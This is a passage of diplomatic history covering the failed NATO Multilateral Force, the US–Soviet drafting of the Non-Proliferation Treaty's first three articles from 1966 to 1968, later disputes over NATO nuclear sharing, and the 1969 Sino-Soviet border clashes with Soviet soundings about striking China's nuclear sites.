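West German officials made Soviet suspicions worse. Defence Minister Kai-Uwe von Hassel said in 1963 that NATO could not keep the unanimity rule for releasing nuclear weapons forever. In the autumn of 1964 Erhard suggested, first privately and then in public, that West Germany and the United States might share nuclear weapons between themselves if NATO could not agree. President Johnson warned him not to pursue this, according to Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017).

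### What Moscow feared

In April 1963 Washington showed Dobrynin a short draft treaty and an explanation that left room for a multilateral force. Dobrynin replied that West Germany's first step would be to replace unanimity with majority voting and so remove the American veto. Soviet officials pointed out that West Germany had already shed most of the limits on conventional arms that it had accepted in 1954. They also feared that German sailors would learn how the warheads and missiles worked, and thought technicians could easily remove the electronic locks.

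Washington answered that the MLF would give West Germany an alternative to a bomb of its own. It also reminded Moscow that China was the only country to have begun a weapons programme with a nuclear power's help. Deutsch's survey supports the American view of what West Germans wanted at the time, but it could not show what a later German government might do with trained crews and a weaker veto, which was Moscow's main worry.

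Khrushchev was less hostile to the fleet than his government's statements suggest. Alberque cites a Soviet memorandum of 2 October 1963 in which Moscow told its Warsaw Pact allies that it would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing if a non-proliferation agreement constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. East Germany asked Moscow at least to keep opposing the MLF in public, for propaganda. A few weeks later Gromyko warned Kennedy of "dire consequences" if West Germany gained access to nuclear weapons.

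Gomułka described the disagreement to his party's central committee in November 1964, a month after Khrushchev's fall. His speech appears in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), a collection of declassified documents. He said Khrushchev had believed that the MLF would not change the balance of forces and might even help to prevent a German national nuclear force. One argument for the MLF was that it would bind West Germany to the United States, which would restrain it and keep it from turning to France for nuclear weapons. Gomułka was listing grievances against a fallen leader, but the 1963 memorandum supports his account. Moscow, too, had client states to satisfy, and they made it harder for Khrushchev to accept a compromise he might have been willing to make.

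### London and Paris

Britain's Conservative government mainly wanted to keep its own nuclear force. The Foreign Office thought Britain could not stay out of a project so important to American–German relations. The Ministry of Defence called the fleet costly, vulnerable and likely to make the Germans want nuclear weapons. Britain joined the planning talks in October 1963 without committing itself, partly to gain a veto over the European option.

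Harold Wilson's Labour government took office a year later and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF) instead. Britain would contribute most of its bombers and its Polaris submarines, and the United States would contribute at least as many submarines. The non-nuclear allies could join a smaller fleet with mixed crews. The United States and Britain would each hold a veto, as would France if it took part. Wilson ruled out a future European force without an American veto. Non-nuclear members would also promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

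Wilson's plan for an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF) would have reduced West Germany from the largest European contributor to a minor partner, so Bonn had little reason to like it. Strauss joked that the ANF was the only fleet to have sunk another, the proposed Multilateral Force, when neither existed. Moscow also objected, because the plan kept the mixed crews.

De Gaulle opposed both plans. He believed that no country would risk destruction for another, so each needed its own nuclear weapons. He saw the MLF as an American attempt to manage France's nuclear weapons, and he did not want West Germany tied more closely to Washington. In November 1964 the French prime minister, Georges Pompidou, said that German membership of the MLF would be incompatible with the Franco-German treaty.

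### Two draft treaties

By 1964 the MLF had produced a deadlock, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years. Moscow would not accept any non-proliferation treaty that allowed the force, and West Germany would not promise to forgo nuclear weapons until the force existed.

American officials looked for assurances that might satisfy both. The State Department's *Draft Position Paper* proposed a letter promising Moscow that the "European clause" of the MLF's charter would not increase the number of independent bodies controlling nuclear weapons. This promise would have limited the European option but left the mixed crews in place.

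On 17 August 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), the negotiating body in Geneva that it co-chaired with the Soviet Union. Moscow answered on 24 September by sending the UN General Assembly the Soviet Union's *U.S.S.R. Draft Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1965). Their key clauses differed as follows:

| | American draft | Soviet draft |
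|---|---|---|
| **Transfer of weapons** | No transfer "into the national control of any non-nuclear State", directly or through an alliance | No transfer "in any form" to the ownership or control of non-nuclear states or groups of such states |
| **Shared control** | Allowed, unless it increases the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons" | No "right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons" |
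| **Allied soldiers** | No separate rule | No transfer to the troops of non-nuclear states, even under an alliance's command |
| **MLF with an American veto** | Allowed | Banned |

The American draft allowed the European option because it limited the number of independent nuclear powers. If France joined a European federation and handed over all its nuclear weapons, the federation would become a nuclear power and France would cease to be one, so the total would stay the same. The federation could then decide by majority vote whether to use the weapons, even if most of its members had never had any.

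Some governments friendly to the United States also disliked this clause. Lord Chalfont, the British delegate in Geneva, said his government would prefer to rule out the possibility. The Egyptian delegate asked whether the members of such an organisation would divide its weapons if it later broke up.

Spurgeon Keeny, a member of the White House staff, read the Soviet draft's ban on participation as covering NATO's existing dual-key arrangements as well as the MLF. But he thought Moscow might drop that language if Washington dropped the MLF.

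The dispute over wording reflected a disagreement about what it means to give someone a weapon. A country can hand over a bomb, or it can keep the bomb and give an ally a vote on using it. It can also let the ally's troops handle the missile while keeping the power to prevent a launch. An American memorandum held by the National Security Archive defined control as "a finger on the button or freedom from veto". It distinguished control from physical access and warned that a treaty worded in terms of access would threaten NATO's existing arrangements.

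In March 1966 the United States amended its draft along these lines. The new text defined control as the right or ability to fire a nuclear weapon without a concurrent decision by an existing nuclear power. It also banned transfers to groups made up only of non-nuclear states. It would still have allowed an MLF with an American veto.

The Soviet delegate replied that under this definition a country could possess nuclear weapons, and even legally own them, without counting as a nuclear power. He asked what would happen if allies rejected the American veto in a crisis or found a way to open the locks, or if NATO ended. The Americans answered that their definition covered the ability to fire the weapons as well as the right to do so, and that Soviet security already depended on American self-restraint. This was a fair reply about weapons under American custody, but it did not address the possibility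 that Washington would give up its veto, which American officials had refused to rule out.

### How the force died

Johnson gave the MLF qualified support in April 1964. He told the State Department to seek agreement by the end of the year, but without "trying to shove the project down the throats" of the allies. By December the plan faced opposition almost everywhere. Liberals in Congress did not want to give the Germans any nuclear power, and conservatives wanted to keep the American monopoly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had never liked the idea. Advisers told Johnson that nobody in Europe wanted it, and France was working against it.

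Wilson's visit to Washington that month gave Johnson a way out. Johnson agreed to study the British proposal, though he understood that no plan would satisfy both London and Bonn. On 17 December he ordered officials to stop pressing the allies to agree. According to Alberque, he had the classified order leaked to the press so that Moscow and the MLF's supporters in the State Department would know about it. Some of those supporters kept working for the force, and Washington did not formally abandon it until 1966. The August 1965 draft still protected a project that Johnson had stopped promoting eight months earlier.

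At the end of May 1965, Defense Secretary McNamara proposed another way to involve the allies in nuclear matters, a committee of NATO defence ministers that would discuss nuclear planning. Its working group on planning, made up of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey, first met in Washington in February 1966. The members discussed the Soviet threat, the forces available to NATO and the likely results of a nuclear war, and later took up targets. In December NATO made the arrangement permanent as the Nuclear Planning Group. West Germany had a permanent seat, but the group owned no missiles and could not order a launch.

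American officials called the fleet a "hardware" solution and the committee a "software" one. Although West Germany had long campaigned for the MLF, the committee suited it because it offered the voice in planning that Bonn had originally wanted. Support for a jointly owned force collapsed in the West German parliament in December 1965. In September 1966 Erhard told Johnson that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer", as long as Germans knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy.

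In January 1966, Senator John Pastore introduced a resolution supporting a non-proliferation treaty. The debate showed that senators would not let the United States give its nuclear weapons to a multilateral force (MLF).

Moscow at first attacked McNamara's committee too. Gromyko called it a way to "camouflage" West German access to nuclear weapons. But by June 1966 Dobrynin was telling William Foster, the American disarmament chief, that the Soviet government was still troubled by the idea of West Germany being able to launch nuclear weapons on its own, but not by NATO's existing arrangements or closer consultation.

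Washington was in a much stronger position with West Germany than Moscow had been with China, because West Germany still relied on American protection. Washington could refuse West Germany a share in missiles and offer it a seat on a committee instead. But it risked West Germany turning to France if the West Germans felt that the superpowers had settled their country's status without them.

Rusk was therefore careful when he met Gromyko in New York on 22 September 1966. The Soviet record of their talk is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966). Gromyko said that a ship with a mixed crew would still give West Germans access to nuclear weapons. Rusk asked the Soviet side to leave his next remark out of the record, but the Soviet note-taker wrote down both the request and the remark. Rusk said that the United States had its own reasons,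 apart from Soviet objections, for never giving West Germany such access.

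## How Washington and Moscow wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, 1966–1968

At the same meeting in New York on 22 September 1966, Rusk proposed that the two governments draft the treaty's first two articles together. He said they could not force other countries to sign, but an agreed text would put them in a much better position to persuade them. Gromyko accepted. He said the end of the MLF and its British variant would satisfy Moscow, and that the two governments had to interpret the treaty the same way if they wanted others to join. The two governments settled the wording within three months, though they never fully agreed on what it allowed.

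### "Any recipient whatsoever"

The talks almost went wrong at the start, when the Soviet delegation told the UN General Assembly on 23 September that Washington was leaving loopholes in the treaty for West Germany. Rusk protested bluntly to Gromyko the next day. Gromyko then made several concessions, which Alberque reconstructs from American records. The treaty would list only what it prohibited, not what it allowed. It would cover warheads, but not the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and it would not ban allies from consulting each other. Both men also accepted that it would not apply in a general war, when "all bets are off". A treaty made up only of prohibitions suited both governments because they could agree on it without Washington having to ask Moscow to endorse NATO's nuclear arrangements.

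Three diplomats from each side then worked on the text. William Foster led the Americans, and Alexei Roshchin, his co-chairman at the ENDC in Geneva, led the Soviets. According to Selezneva, they considered three ways to word the ban on transferring nuclear weapons: naming military alliances and groups of states, naming no recipient, or banning transfer to "any recipient whatsoever".

By the end of September the group had agreed on wording that named alliances, and Foster tentatively accepted it, but Washington overruled him. Any reader would have recognised the wording as a reference to the MLF, and the State Department, with Johnson's support, was unwilling to accept "a public funeral for the MLF", according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The American government had already given up the fleet in private, but it did not want to announce this in a treaty that it would then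 have to ask West Germany to sign.

Gromyko met Johnson on 10 October and told reporters that both countries were "striving to reach agreement". *Gromyko, Johnson Talk On A-Spread* (1966), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that he only shrugged when asked about the war in Vietnam. Rusk assured Gromyko the same day that West Germany would never be able to fire a nuclear weapon without American consent. Gromyko accepted that Washington intended this, but reserved judgement about the intentions of "others".

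Johnson reportedly gave the next American text "not one chance in a hundred" of Soviet acceptance. On 18 November Gromyko told the American chargé in Moscow that the Soviet government was "somewhat surprised" by the proposed wording of Article I, according to his record of the meeting, *Reception of US Charge d'Affaires in the USSR* (Gromyko 1966). In December the two sides settled on "any recipient whatsoever", which covers an alliance without naming one. According to Selezneva, Gromyko proposed the phrase after Foster warned that Washington would not sign a treaty that banned nuclear sharing.

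### Articles I and II, clause by clause

Article I binds the nuclear powers, and Article II binds everyone else.

| Clause | What it prohibits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Article I, transfer** | Giving nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or control over them to anyone, "directly, or indirectly" | Supplying missiles and aircraft without warheads; keeping American-held warheads in allied countries |
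| **Article I, assistance** | Helping, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them | Help from one nuclear power to another |
| **Article II, receipt** | Accepting such weapons or control over them "from any transferor whatsoever" | Taking part in an alliance's nuclear planning |
| **Article II, manufacture** | Making or otherwise acquiring them | Enriching uranium and storing fissile material under safeguards |
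| **Article II, assistance** | Seeking or receiving help to make them | Giving such help to another non-nuclear state |

To reach this text, Moscow dropped its bans on "participation" in nuclear arrangements and on "access" to the weapons. It also dropped clauses against training allied troops to use the weapons and against stationing the weapons in allied countries, and so withdrew its objections to those already in Europe. Washington gave up the option of creating a fleet whose warheads its non-nuclear allies would own or control, even if the United States kept a veto. No such fleet existed at the time. Washington also gave up its own definition of "control", which the treaty leaves undefined. Still, Moscow got what it most wanted, a treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of West German control in peacetime.

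The two governments agreed that the treaty should also cover "other nuclear explosive devices". In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and Brazil and India wanted the right to develop devices for such work. Washington and Moscow both refused because such a device could also destroy a city.

Egypt noticed the gap in the last row of the table and proposed that Article II also forbid one non-nuclear state to help another build nuclear weapons. The Soviets were willing to agree but dropped the idea when the United States objected, and they later joined the Americans in publicly rejecting it. Neither government wanted to reopen the two articles.

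The treaty does not define "manufacture" either. In the spring of 1968 Australian officials asked a visiting American team how close to a bomb the treaty would let them go, so that they would not be behind if India or Japan suddenly withdrew. The Americans said Australia could go quite close: it could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under safeguards, and study plutonium metallurgy in the laboratory. Making initiators, the parts that start the chain reaction, would look suspicious, and a prototype explosive would clearly break the treaty.

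### Bargaining with the allies

Washington was negotiating with Moscow and with its own allies at the same time. Selezneva calls the outcome a "double compromise", because the American position was already a compromise with NATO governments before Soviet diplomats saw it. Moscow also had allies to consider but was much freer to decide for itself.

The NATO governments knew about the talks, but Washington had not consulted them on the wording. When they learned in December 1966 that the superpowers had agreed on the basic articles, West Germany reacted most sharply, and its new chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, attacked Foster personally in public. In January West German diplomats put twelve detailed questions to Foster about what the treaty would allow. American officials reduced these to four, and after several months of talks Bonn accepted the answers:

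- The treaty does not prohibit the transfer of delivery vehicles, as long as no bombs or warheads go with them.
- It does not cover consultation and planning among allies, as long as these do not lead to a transfer of weapons or control.
- It does not cover American weapons on allied territory, because the United States keeps control of them unless there is a decision to go to war. At that point the treaty would "no longer be controlling".
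- A federated European state could inherit a member's nuclear status only if it controlled its own defence and the foreign policy connected with it. A looser multilateral body could not receive the weapons.

The last answer kept a much narrower version of the "European option".

Washington then had to decide how much to ask of Moscow. Formal Soviet approval was unlikely, but a public objection would have given opponents in West Germany and Italy a reason to reject the treaty. According to Alberque, American officials therefore aimed for Soviet "silence, or non-contradiction". On 28 April 1967 Foster handed Roshchin the questions and answers in Geneva. He did not ask for comments, but warned that Soviet opposition would cause very serious problems.

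More than a year before it signed the treaty, Moscow saw from the answers how Washington would interpret the articles. It did not dispute any of the answers, but it did not agree with them either, and said only that one-sided interpretations would not bind it. The Americans replied that they alone were responsible for what they told their allies. Washington published the answers in July 1968, during the Senate's hearings on the treaty.

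### The identical drafts of August 1967

As co-chairmen of the ENDC, Foster and Roshchin settled the text between themselves before the other delegations saw it. They often traded clauses. Moscow accepted a conference to review the treaty, for example, and Foster in return reluctantly accepted the Soviet rules for amending it. When they could not agree, they put the matter off. By the spring of 1967 the main unsettled questions were safeguards and security assurances, and Foster pressed Roshchin to present the treaty without them.

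Roshchin was reluctant, and the June war between Israel and its Arab neighbours delayed Moscow's answer for nearly two months. On 10 August Foster told Rusk that the Soviets would go ahead if Washington accepted a few small changes. One was that the co-chairmen should not announce that they were willing to accept amendments, because Moscow feared this would bring a flood of them. Rusk was delighted, according to the *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967). He then called back because he realised they might present the draft on the day Kiesinger arrived in Washington. He suggested telling the Germans first, but Foster was afraid of leaks.

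The Soviets would not submit a joint document, so on 24 August 1967 the two governments gave the ENDC separate but identical drafts of the treaty. Article III, on safeguards, was blank in both.

### How the co-chairmen filled Article III

Both governments wanted safeguards in non-nuclear states, but they disagreed about whose inspectors should apply them. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors. Moscow saw this as allies inspecting one another and wanted the IAEA to carry out the inspections. Euratom's members feared that IAEA inspectors would spy on their industries. They also feared that France, as a nuclear power exempt from the treaty's inspections, would gain a commercial advantage over the rest.

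In March 1967 Washington proposed that the IAEA verify Euratom's own safeguards. If the two organisations had not agreed within three years on how to do this, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The Euratom countries rejected this "guillotine" clause. Washington took it out, and in April Roshchin rejected the new version as well.

Progress came from informal talks below the level of the co-chairmen. After Foster and Roshchin met on 26 August, two Soviet diplomats invited two Americans to go through the rival drafts. The Soviets were frank about their instructions, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1967). They said Moscow would reject the word "multilateral" but might accept that countries could negotiate with the IAEA "individually or together with other states". They could not agree to a three-year transition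 period because their guidelines allowed only eighteen months.

On 1 September Roshchin gave Foster a compromise draft that he had not yet cleared with Moscow. He said he would recommend it but could not predict the answer. Foster replied that he could not speak for Washington or its allies, but would advise trying the draft out on them. The two men agreed to be as discreet as possible.

A more detailed volume of the American agency's history, released by the U.S. Department of State, reproduces the draft. Inspection would cover nuclear material wherever a country used it for peaceful purposes, and countries would have two years from the treaty's entry into force to conclude agreements with the IAEA. The draft did not mention Euratom, but both delegations understood that Euratom could negotiate for its members. This mattered because Euratom legally owned all its members' civilian fissile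 material, and even the host countries' officials needed its consent to inspect four of the plants.

The allies took two months to respond. West Germany objected that Euratom was not a "state" and so might not be able to negotiate under the draft. Italy thought the draft still contained a guillotine. On 2 November, after difficult talks among the Euratom governments, Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, offered Roshchin a revised first sentence, under which countries would accept safeguards as set out in "an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with the IAEA". The aim was to let the agency check Euratom's inspections without repeating them all. Gromyko replied that he would not accept an arrangement in which the IAEA merely checked Euratom's papers. A West German note later that month described much the same arrangement.

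In early December Johnson announced that the United States would open all its nuclear activities to IAEA inspection except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer. These offers answered some complaints that the treaty discriminated against non-nuclear states, but the Soviet Union refused any inspection on its own territory. The allies were still divided, and some State Department officials wanted to turn compulsory safeguards into a recommendation. Henry Owen, one of these officials, wanted to make the change unless Moscow accepted the November text by 15 January 1968.

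On that day Roshchin asked Fisher whether the November text was Washington's best offer. Told that it was, he said Moscow would accept it if Fisher publicly repeated an earlier remark that safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA could not conceivably be anything other than IAEA safeguards. Three days later the two governments presented complete drafts, again separate but identical. Article III now required every non-nuclear party to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material and attached safeguards to nuclear exports. The details of Euratom's inspections were left for later talks with the IAEA.

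### What other states obtained

The other members of the ENDC had little part in this, and many resented it. They spent much of late 1967 in Geneva waiting for the co-chairmen. When the session ended, the co-chairmen left the other delegations' papers out of the committee's report to prevent an early debate in the General Assembly.

But these countries did change the parts of the treaty that the superpowers cared about less. Mexico's proposals led to an article on disarmament and another protecting the right to form regional nuclear-free zones. Mexico also helped to strengthen the provisions on peaceful nuclear energy and to obtain an article offering non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The disarmament article, now Article VI, commits all parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. At Sweden's request, the co-chairmen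 added an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament. But they rejected every attempt to name a specific measure or set a date, including India's call to end production of fissile material for weapons.

Italy, West Germany and Japan did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever while the nuclear powers kept theirs. Italy proposed a fixed term, and the superpowers agreed that a conference would decide after twenty-five years whether to extend the treaty. A review conference would meet five years after the treaty entered into force and, thanks to Sweden, every five years after that if a majority asked for one. Amendments would bind only the countries that ratified them. The original Soviet plan would have let a majority that included the nuclear powers amend the treaty for everyone.

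Non-nuclear states gained least on the question of their own security. Many wanted a promise that nuclear powers would not attack them with nuclear weapons. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had offered this promise in 1966, but only to countries with no nuclear weapons on their soil, which would have excluded West Germany. The American version excluded any state that took part in an attack with a nuclear power's help, and Foster told Roshchin that Washington would presume such help in any attack by a Warsaw Pact country. Each government rejected the other's version, and the treaty contains no such promise.

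Washington and Moscow agreed on a Security Council resolution about helping the victims of a nuclear attack, but it added nothing to what the UN Charter already required. Rusk had explained to Gromyko that Washington would not go further because a firm promise could bring the United States into a nuclear war with the Soviet Union if China attacked India and Moscow backed China. He did not want to run that risk just to get India's signature on the treaty.

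### The General Assembly vote

The superpowers were in a hurry because a conference of non-nuclear states was due to meet in August 1968, and they feared it would make demands they could not accept. Both lobbied UN members hard. But when the two delegations counted likely votes together on 13 May, they found only 60 to 80 countries willing to support their resolution, and they decided to make "cosmetic changes".

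Ten days later the American and Soviet representatives, Arthur Goldberg and Vasily Kuznetsov, agreed on the last revisions, most of which drew on Mexican and Yugoslav proposals. The resolution would now "commend" the treaty instead of endorsing it. Fisher had warned Latin American delegates that any amendment could lead to many more, and a Chilean diplomat complained that he was using "arguments of authority". On 12 June the General Assembly approved the resolution by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. China, which was outside the UN, had already called the treaty a landmark in anti-Chinese collusion. France said it would not sign but would behave as the signatories did.

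Joint pressure from the superpowers did not always succeed. In January 1968 Kosygin persuaded India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, to include a favourable reference to non-proliferation in a joint statement. Two weeks later the American ambassador argued at length to the Indian foreign secretary that India should sign the treaty. In April an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing, apparently for domestic political reasons. Romania, a member of the Warsaw Pact, also resisted appeals from both Washington and Moscow and proposed its own amendments, though it signed the treaty the day it opened for signature.

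Sixty-two countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. Roshchin had told Foster privately that West Germany would have to join before the nuclear powers finished ratifying it. Moscow agreed to ratify on 24 November 1969, and West Germany signed four days later. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

### Does NATO's nuclear sharing break the treaty?

Some non-nuclear members of NATO still keep aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs and train pilots to deliver them. Moscow long held that this violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but seldom pressed the objection while its own nuclear weapons were stationed in Warsaw Pact countries. It withdrew those weapons after the Cold War and grew more critical. In 2014 Russia made the accusation at an official NPT meeting for the first time. In April 2015 its delegate, Mikhail Ulyanov, told the treaty's review conference that NATO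 violated Articles I and II when servicemen from non-nuclear states trained to use the weapons and took part in nuclear planning.

NATO replies that the arrangements predate the treaty, that negotiators addressed them fully and that the signatories accepted them. It adds that Moscow later signed other arms control treaties without requiring any change to the arrangements. Alberque, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, says the Russian charge is based on a misreading of the history. Selezneva, who writes for a Russian institute, describes the result of the 1966 talks as "an agreement to disagree". She links the tougher language of 2015 to Washington's accusation that Russia had broken the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, though she thinks the underlying irritation was much older.

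The drafting record supports NATO's position on training and planning. Soviet negotiators proposed wording that would have banned or restricted both, then withdrew it knowing what the Americans wanted to protect. But the record does not show that Moscow agreed the arrangements were lawful, because Moscow refused to be bound by the American answers of April 1967.

NATO's argument about wartime is easier to challenge. The allies would receive the bombs only after a decision to go to war, when, in the American view, the treaty would no longer apply. Gromyko had accepted in 1966 that the treaty would not restrain countries in a general war, but the text contains no such exception, and the many governments that joined later had no part in that conversation. In 1985 the treaty's review conference called for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". Before the 2000 review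 conference, the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states, proposed declaring the treaty binding "at all times and in all circumstances".

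## Soviet hints of a strike on China, 1969

In August 1969, while Washington and Moscow were preparing to ratify the NPT, a Soviet diplomat asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants. American officials had raised the idea of acting against those plants in 1963 and 1964, and Moscow had declined. By August 1969, China had the bomb, Khrushchev had fallen, and Soviet and Chinese soldiers had been killing each other on the border for five months.

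### Fighting on the Ussuri River

An 1860 treaty had made the Ussuri River part of the border. Moscow held that the line ran along the Chinese bank, which gave it all the islands, while Beijing regarded the treaty as one of several that Russia had forced on a weak China. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) uses Chinese and Russian memoirs and scholarship to explain why Mao chose to fight over an empty island. Clashes between border patrols were getting worse, and the Soviet army was building up nearby. In August 1968 the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia and then claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries. Mao apparently wanted to deter an attack on China by teaching Moscow a "bitter lesson".

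On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao Island. The next morning a smaller Chinese group marched towards the island in full view. Soviet border guards came to order them off, as they usually did, and the Chinese opened fire. Some 50 Soviet soldiers died, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001). On 15 March the two sides fought there again for nine hours, with about 2,000 Chinese troops facing at least 50 Soviet tanks and armoured carriers. Most historians think the Soviets started this second battle in retaliation.

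Mao then reportedly told his army to stop fighting, but he had misjudged the Soviet reaction. China had attacked a country with far stronger conventional and nuclear forces, so Soviet leaders could not tell what it might do next.

### Offers of talks, mixed with threats

On 21 March Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Mao on the direct line between the two governments. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Moscow formally proposed border talks on 29 March and again on 11 April. Beijing responded to the second note by saying it would answer later, and added "please calm down a little and do not get excited".

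Soviet radio had meanwhile begun to threaten China in Mandarin broadcasts. On 15 March it told listeners that Soviet nuclear rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had no rockets able to carry nuclear warheads. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow called the story a "provocative false rumor". Throughout the year, Moscow hinted at nuclear attack in newspapers and broadcasts and then denied any such intention.

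The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told Mao in April that the Soviets were making "an empty show of strength". On 24 May Beijing said it would negotiate only if Moscow first admitted that the border treaties were unequal, which Moscow had refused to do in the 1964 talks. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, the western region that contained China's nuclear test site. The attack surprised Mao, who had agreed with his marshals in July that a major war was unlikely.

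Washington and Moscow had already shared some intelligence on Chinese weapons that spring. On 5 May Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told Dobrynin that the United States had found about 15 suspected weapons sites in China near the Mongolian border, and asked whether Moscow knew of them. Two weeks later Dobrynin replied that 28 launching pads were under construction near Mongolia, with more around Beijing. The State Department published the exchange in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East*. The exchange was small, but it may have encouraged Moscow to think that Washington would discuss more.

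### Davydov's question

On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under cover as a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked "point blank" how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman, taken by surprise, said he could not predict exactly what his government would do, but he thought it would view a major Sino-Soviet conflict "with considerable concern" and would want to keep out of it.

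Other Soviet officials had been saying similar things. In April Kosygin's son-in-law and a colleague said in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. During the summer Moscow asked the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy how they would react to a nuclear attack on China. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, reported some of this to Nixon on 22 August. He wrote in *Morning Briefing Items* (Kissinger 1969) that the Australian party's leaders expected a large Soviet operation against China, and that a Soviet second secretary had asked about China's nuclear facilities that week. Nixon therefore knew of the question within four days.

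Moscow asked much more cautiously than Kennedy had. Harriman took a presidential instruction to Khrushchev himself, while Davydov was a junior diplomat whose words Moscow could easily disown. Davydov also asked for less. He sought at most American acquiescence, whereas some of Kennedy's planners had hoped the Soviets would take part.

On 27 August the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking Communist governments in Eastern Europe about a possible attack on China's nuclear programme. He did not mention that a Soviet diplomat had asked the United States the same thing. Gerson argues that Helms's disclosure did more than anything else to convince Beijing that the Soviet threats were real. Chinese leaders probably reasoned that an attack might be close if Washington took the Soviet enquiries seriously enough to make them public.

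The dates only partly support this argument. Gerson presents two Chinese orders as responses to Helms. The first, of 27 August, set up a group to prepare evacuations and air-raid defences, and the second, of 28 August, mobilised the border provinces. But Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in summer, and American newspapers carried the story on 28 August, so the first order probably came before the news. Beijing had also already cited an American newspaper report of Soviet soundings in June. The ambush at Tielieketi may have alarmed Mao as much as anything Helms said.

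### Why Washington would not acquiesce

Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon on 10 September that Davydov was very unlikely to know what Soviet leaders were discussing, and that his questions at the lunch were "curiosities rather than signals". Rogers put the chance of a Soviet strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Kissinger took the questions more seriously, and wrote on a staff paper that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Two days before the lunch he had received a report from Allen Whiting, a China scholar with access to secret intelligence, warning that a Soviet attack was becoming more likely. Whiting also argued that the crisis gave Washington an opening to Beijing, because China now needed a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

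According to Kissinger's memoirs, Nixon had told the National Security Council in mid-August that letting the Soviet Union crush China would be against American interests. Kissinger was writing after the opening to China had made both men famous, so he had reason to stress their foresight. But the papers of 1969 contain similar reasoning. An interagency study of 17 October, also in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, predicted that a victorious Soviet Union would be harder to deal with and would gain influence in Asia to America's detriment. It warned that taking Moscow's side might make the Soviets more willing to attack.

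The same study found that a Sino-Soviet war would not necessarily hurt the United States if the two sides used only conventional weapons and no other country joined in. Such a war would drain both rivals and reduce their aid to North Vietnam, which the United States was then fighting. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, had gone further on 28 August, writing that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called Hyland's analysis "1st rate".

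The journalist Patrick Tyler argues that the administration was willing to accept a Soviet attack on China in return for help in ending the Vietnam War, a thesis Burr calls controversial. Hyland's memorandum shows that at least one official saw advantages in a strike, but Kissinger's advice to Nixon is evidence against Tyler's thesis.

The State Department's outside consultants were gloomier than Hyland. On 29 August they said that a Soviet attack would inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen Mao, and that even a non-nuclear strike would destabilise Asia and Europe. They urged Washington to "avoid any whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson addressed this concern on 5 September, when he told the American Political Science Association that the United States would not exploit the quarrel or take sides in it, but would be deeply concerned if it grew into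 a major breach of the peace.

On 29 September Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets might be "using us" to give the impression that Washington was secretly in on their plans and would not mind an attack. He asked permission to have American diplomats deplore the reports of a planned strike. Nixon initialled the request, though Burr could not establish whether it reached the State Department. Nixon and Kissinger had decided to stay neutral in public. Within that neutrality, Kissinger wanted to "lean toward China", for example by allowing more trade, without drawing the United States into the dispute.

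### The airport meeting and China's nuclear alert

In early September Kosygin was in Hanoi for the funeral of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, and asked his hosts to propose a meeting to the Chinese. Mao took several days to agree. By then Kosygin had reached Soviet Central Asia on his way home, and he had to turn back east via Irkutsk. On 11 September he met Zhou at Beijing airport, which he did not leave during the visit. Mao had ordered troops to the airport because some Chinese leaders feared that Kosygin's aircraft would be carrying commandos, as a Soviet aircraft had in Czechoslovakia the year before.

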